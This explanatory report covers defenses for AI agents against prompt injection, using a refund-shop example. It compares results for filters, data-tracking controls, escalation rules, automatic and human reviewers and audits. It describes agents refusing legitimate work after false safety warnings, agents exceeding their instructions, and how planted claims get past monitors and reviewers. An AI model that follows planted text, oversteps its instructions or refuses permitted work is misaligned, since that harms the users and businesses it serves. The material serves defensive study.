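Data labels record where a claim came from, not whether it is true. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tests defenses against planted claims that alter a task instead of replacing it. In one case, the user has told the agent to rely on the platform's order record, which authorizes a refund of $899.99, but a buyer submits evidence that the refund should be $1,074.99.

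The benchmark has 90 such cases, which Zhang and colleagues ran on five models. The table shows the average results.

| Defense | How it works | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| DRIFT isolation | Uses a model to remove suspicious text | 6.6% | 98.0% |
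| ARGUS | Requires evidence that supports each action | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| Progent | Restricts the tools and values the agent can use | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| CaMeL | Requires important values to come from trusted fields | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Progent did little to stop the attacks because they used tools that the task needed. DRIFT's filter cut the success rate of planted goals, such as "issue a refund of $1,074.99", from 15.0% to 2.4%. It cut the success rate of false statements about the current situation, such as "the authorized refund total is $1,074.99", only from 18.6% to 12.1%.

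CaMeL, which tracks data much as FIDES does, stopped almost every attack but completed few tasks. Suppose the refund shop sent every unfinished task to the employee and lost $40 to each successful attack. Even if every request carried an attack, CaMeL would cost more per request (about $9.13) than no defense (at most $8.43). If each successful attack cost $500 instead, CaMeL would be cheaper than no defense once about one request in ten carried an attack.

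CaMeL can be much more useful on other tasks. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) cites an earlier result in which CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Zhang and colleagues' tasks often require the agent to find a value in retrieved material, which is where strict tracking reduces usefulness most. Zhang and colleagues also wrote CaMeL's rules for these tasks themselves, and different rules might have blocked less legitimate work.

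Aljumaily and colleagues tested a similar idea, a monitor outside the model that allows only the actions and values the user's request covers. Two small Qwen2.5 models proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of runs, and the monitor let through 1.3% and 7.7%. The larger model completed 99% of ordinary tasks with or without the monitor. The smaller model's completion rate rose from 50% to 71% because the monitor also blocked that model's own mistakes.

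All the successful attacks were on one of the 13 tasks, in which the agent was allowed to write a report on pressure readings and the attacker got it to write a false one. With the larger model, the attack on this task succeeded in all 12 runs. The monitor could check whether the agent was allowed to write the report, but not whether the readings in it were true. Another agent that later relied on the report would receive a false signal from a source it had reason to trust.

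Zhang and colleagues suggest accepting each important value only from a source with the authority to set it. The refund agent could take the amount only from the order record. That would stop the inflated refund, but not a false claim that a vase arrived broken, because no record in the shop's database shows whether it did.

### Escalating because of what the action would do

A designer can limit the damage from a false signal without knowing whether the signal is false. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. Detecting such an attack is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context, so OpenAI concludes that a system should limit the harm even when an attack succeeds.

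OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to mislead the worker, so other software limits how much each customer can receive. Similarly, when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, a separate check can block the transfer, or show the user what it would send and ask for confirmation. OpenAI does not report how often this check fails.

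The refund shop could escalate every refund above $100, however confident the agent is. An attacker who falsified the accuracy figure could then gain at most $100 per request. The worst-case rule sets the same limit if one report in ten may be false.

If 50 of every 1,000 requests exceed the limit, reviewing them costs $500. The shop can still lose money on smaller refunds, so it also needs to limit each customer's total refunds. Customers can force a review by asking for a large refund, so this rule prevents suppressed escalations better than forced ones.

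In many jobs, few actions would need review for being irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 actions by agents using its models and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. However, a Claude model made these judgments, and almost half the actions were in software engineering, where mistakes are often easy to undo. A refund agent sends money out of the business every time it acts, so it needs a review rule based on the amount refunded.

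*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes rules for agents that manage servers, based on both the action and where it takes place. The agent can always read data. It can change a development system freely, but it needs approval to change a live one and can't delete anything there.

### Who reviews the dangerous actions?

Escalation by consequence protects the shop only if the reviewer notices the danger. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

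A separate model that Anthropic uses as an automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where none of their own files were at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, users approve 97% of such requests in ordinary use.

Suppose the refund shop's employee missed wrong refunds as often as these testers missed dangerous commands. Escalating the 60% request would then cost

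$10 + 0.40 × 0.864 × $40 = $23.82

on average, compared with $16 for paying it without a review. A rule that sends too many actions to a person can therefore leave the shop worse off than no rule. Human approval also helps only if the person sees what the agent will actually do.

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, instead relies on a second model. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this separate reviewer agent decides whether Codex may take an action outside its sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. OpenAI reports that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than when a person approves these actions, and that the reviewer approved 99.1% of the actions it received on internal traffic. These figures show that the reviewer reduces interruptions, but they reveal little about security, since a reviewer that approved everything would have a 100% approval rate.

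An outside test commissioned by Anthropic gives some evidence of security. Planted text succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.0% of attempts without the reviewer and 5.8% with it. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with Anthropic's reviewer, but those models resisted almost every attack without it, so the reviewer had few attacks left to stop.

Adding a human reviewer to strict controls may not help if the reviewer sees only the most severe actions. In simulations by Aljumaily and colleagues, requiring approval for severe actions added no protection because their monitor already blocked all the unauthorized ones. The remaining harm fell by 62% when reviewers also checked less severe actions taken after the agent had read untrusted data. This required 0.57 reviews per ordinary task, which would cost $5.70 at the refund shop's prices, more than the $2 expected loss on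 a request with a clear receipt. The simulations used assumed error rates for the reviewers.

### A second source with different weaknesses

Checking a signal against a second source helps only if the second can be right when the first is wrong. Suppose 60% of refunds are right. A checking model reads each customer's message and labels every right refund "safe", but planted text fools it on 60% of the wrong ones. The probability that a "safe" refund is right is

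0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 71%,

so the agent should escalate.

The shop adds a second checker that makes mistakes equally often but independently. Both now label a wrong refund "safe" only 36% of the time, and the probability that a refund with two "safe" labels is right becomes

0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.36) = 81%.

The agent should pay. But if both checkers read the same message and the same planted text misleads them, the second labels it safe whenever the first does, so the second label adds no information and the probability stays at 71%. An agent that treats the labels as independent still calculates 81% and pays, so adding the second checker raises the shop's average cost from $10 to $11.43.

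Even very different reviewers can share weaknesses. In Anthropic's experiment, the human testers rejected 15% of the dangerous commands that the automatic reviewer blocked (137 of 937), but only 5% of those it allowed (6 of 116). Adding the testers to the automatic reviewer would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to just 89.6%. Perhaps the commands that the automatic reviewer missed also looked less dangerous to people.

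Planted text is less likely to mislead both an agent and its reviewer if the reviewer never sees it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic reviewer that sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the files and web pages the agent has read or the agent's own explanations. Text planted in a file or web page can therefore mislead the agent, but it can't reach the reviewer directly.

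In an earlier test, this reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data and 17% of 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

Keeping the reviewer blind limits what it can check. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. In the refund shop, a blind reviewer could check that a payment matched an order, but it couldn't judge a photograph of the damage.

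Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, use a similar reviewer, which sees the instructions, the user's request and a cleaned-up history of the agent's actions. They report that attacks succeeded 0.65% of the time and that usefulness fell by 1.45% on average. However, they used standard handwritten attacks, none designed to beat this defense. The history includes short summaries of tool outputs, so a false claim might still reach the reviewer.

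A record that the attacker can't edit is often a better second source than another model. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) planted false warnings in documents to stop agents from doing legitimate work, which is similar to forcing an escalation. On 51 tasks, the warnings stopped Gemini 3 Flash from finishing 9.8% of the work it could otherwise do. This rose to 86.3% when the model had instructions to put caution first.

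Xiao then labeled the sources and told agents to check each warning against an authoritative record or the underlying content before refusing to act. With these changes, three models completed 73% to 100% of 15 document tasks, up from 13% to 33% with the cautious instructions. Forging the source labels made little difference, and some agents still checked the record. When Xiao falsified the record too, the agents refused to act in 93% to 100% of cases, the right response to what the record showed.

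The benefit was smaller on 16 publishing tasks, where the new instructions raised GPT-5.4's completion rate only from 31% to 38%. An agent that learns to discount warnings might also ignore a real one. On seven document tasks with truly confidential material, one model disclosed it once under the new instructions and never under the original ones. That difference is too small to show whether the new instructions make agents more likely to ignore real warnings.

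The courier's record already gives the refund shop a good second source for claims about missing parcels. For damaged goods, the shop could ask for the item back and have warehouse staff inspect it. A returned item is harder to fake than a photograph, but the process takes days and the shop pays the postage.

### Random audits of what the agent did alone

An attacker who gets a false claim paid without a review may never face another check. The shop can change this by having an employee investigate a random sample of paid refunds. These audits also supply the missing outcomes that a calibration test needs.

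Suppose the fraud-checking service marks refunds as 95% likely to be right, and the shop audits 20 of them, which costs $200. The audit has about a 92% chance of finding two or fewer errors if the claim is true, but only about a 9% chance if the true accuracy is 75%. The shop could therefore stop relying on the service if the audit finds three or more errors.

| True accuracy | Chance of passing (two or fewer errors in 20) |
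|---|---|
| 95% | 92% |
| 85% | 40% |
| 75% | 9% |
| 60% | 0.4% |

A service whose true accuracy is 85% often passes the audit, but this matters little here because the agent should still pay a request at 85%. The audit is most likely to catch a false figure where it would do the most harm.

Twenty audits are too few for a business with a higher cost ratio. At a ratio of 50, the threshold is 98%, and the business needs to tell a 99% accurate source from a 96% accurate one. Doing this as reliably would take about 200 audits.

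The shop also has to decide how quickly it wants to find a problem. If it audits 5% of payments, it needs about 400 payments to collect 20 audits. Over those 400 payments, a service whose true accuracy had fallen to 60% would cost the shop $2,400 more than reviewing the requests. Auditing 20% would reduce the loss to $600, but the audits would cost $2,000 per 1,000 payments instead of $500.

Rare, targeted lies are much harder to catch. Suppose an otherwise accurate service gives false information about ten refund requests in every 1,000, each for an accomplice. A random audit of 20 requests has an 18% chance of including any of those ten, and one extra error usually wouldn't make the service fail. It would pass about 89% of the time, compared with 92% if it were always honest. The lies would cost the shop $300 more than reviewing those ten requests.

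The shop can improve its chances of catching a lie by auditing risky groups more often. If all ten lies concern new accounts, and there are 100 of those, a random audit of 20 has a 90% chance of including at least one lie. The shop would still need some audits of everyone else, since it can't be sure it has chosen the right group.

The audits need evidence from a source other than the attacker, because an employee who rereads the customer's message may be misled by the same false story as the agent. If the suspect source is another company's secret model, the shop may need a cryptographic audit to confirm that the model it tested is the one in use.

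Estimating how often harm occurs overall requires a random sample of cases, not just those that already look suspicious. Anthropic used a model to grade Claude Code sessions that its safety software had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with human approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. These figures don't show the overall rate of harm because the sample leaves out harm that the software never flagged.

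Audits can also deter fraud, but only if getting caught is expensive. If the shop audits 5% of refunds and merely takes back the money, a false claim for $40 is still worth $38 on average. The customer would have to lose another $760 when caught for the claim to stop being worthwhile. If the shop audited 20% of refunds, that extra loss would need to be $160. Closing the account might be a large enough penalty to deter a regular customer, but not a thief using a stolen account, who would lose nothing.
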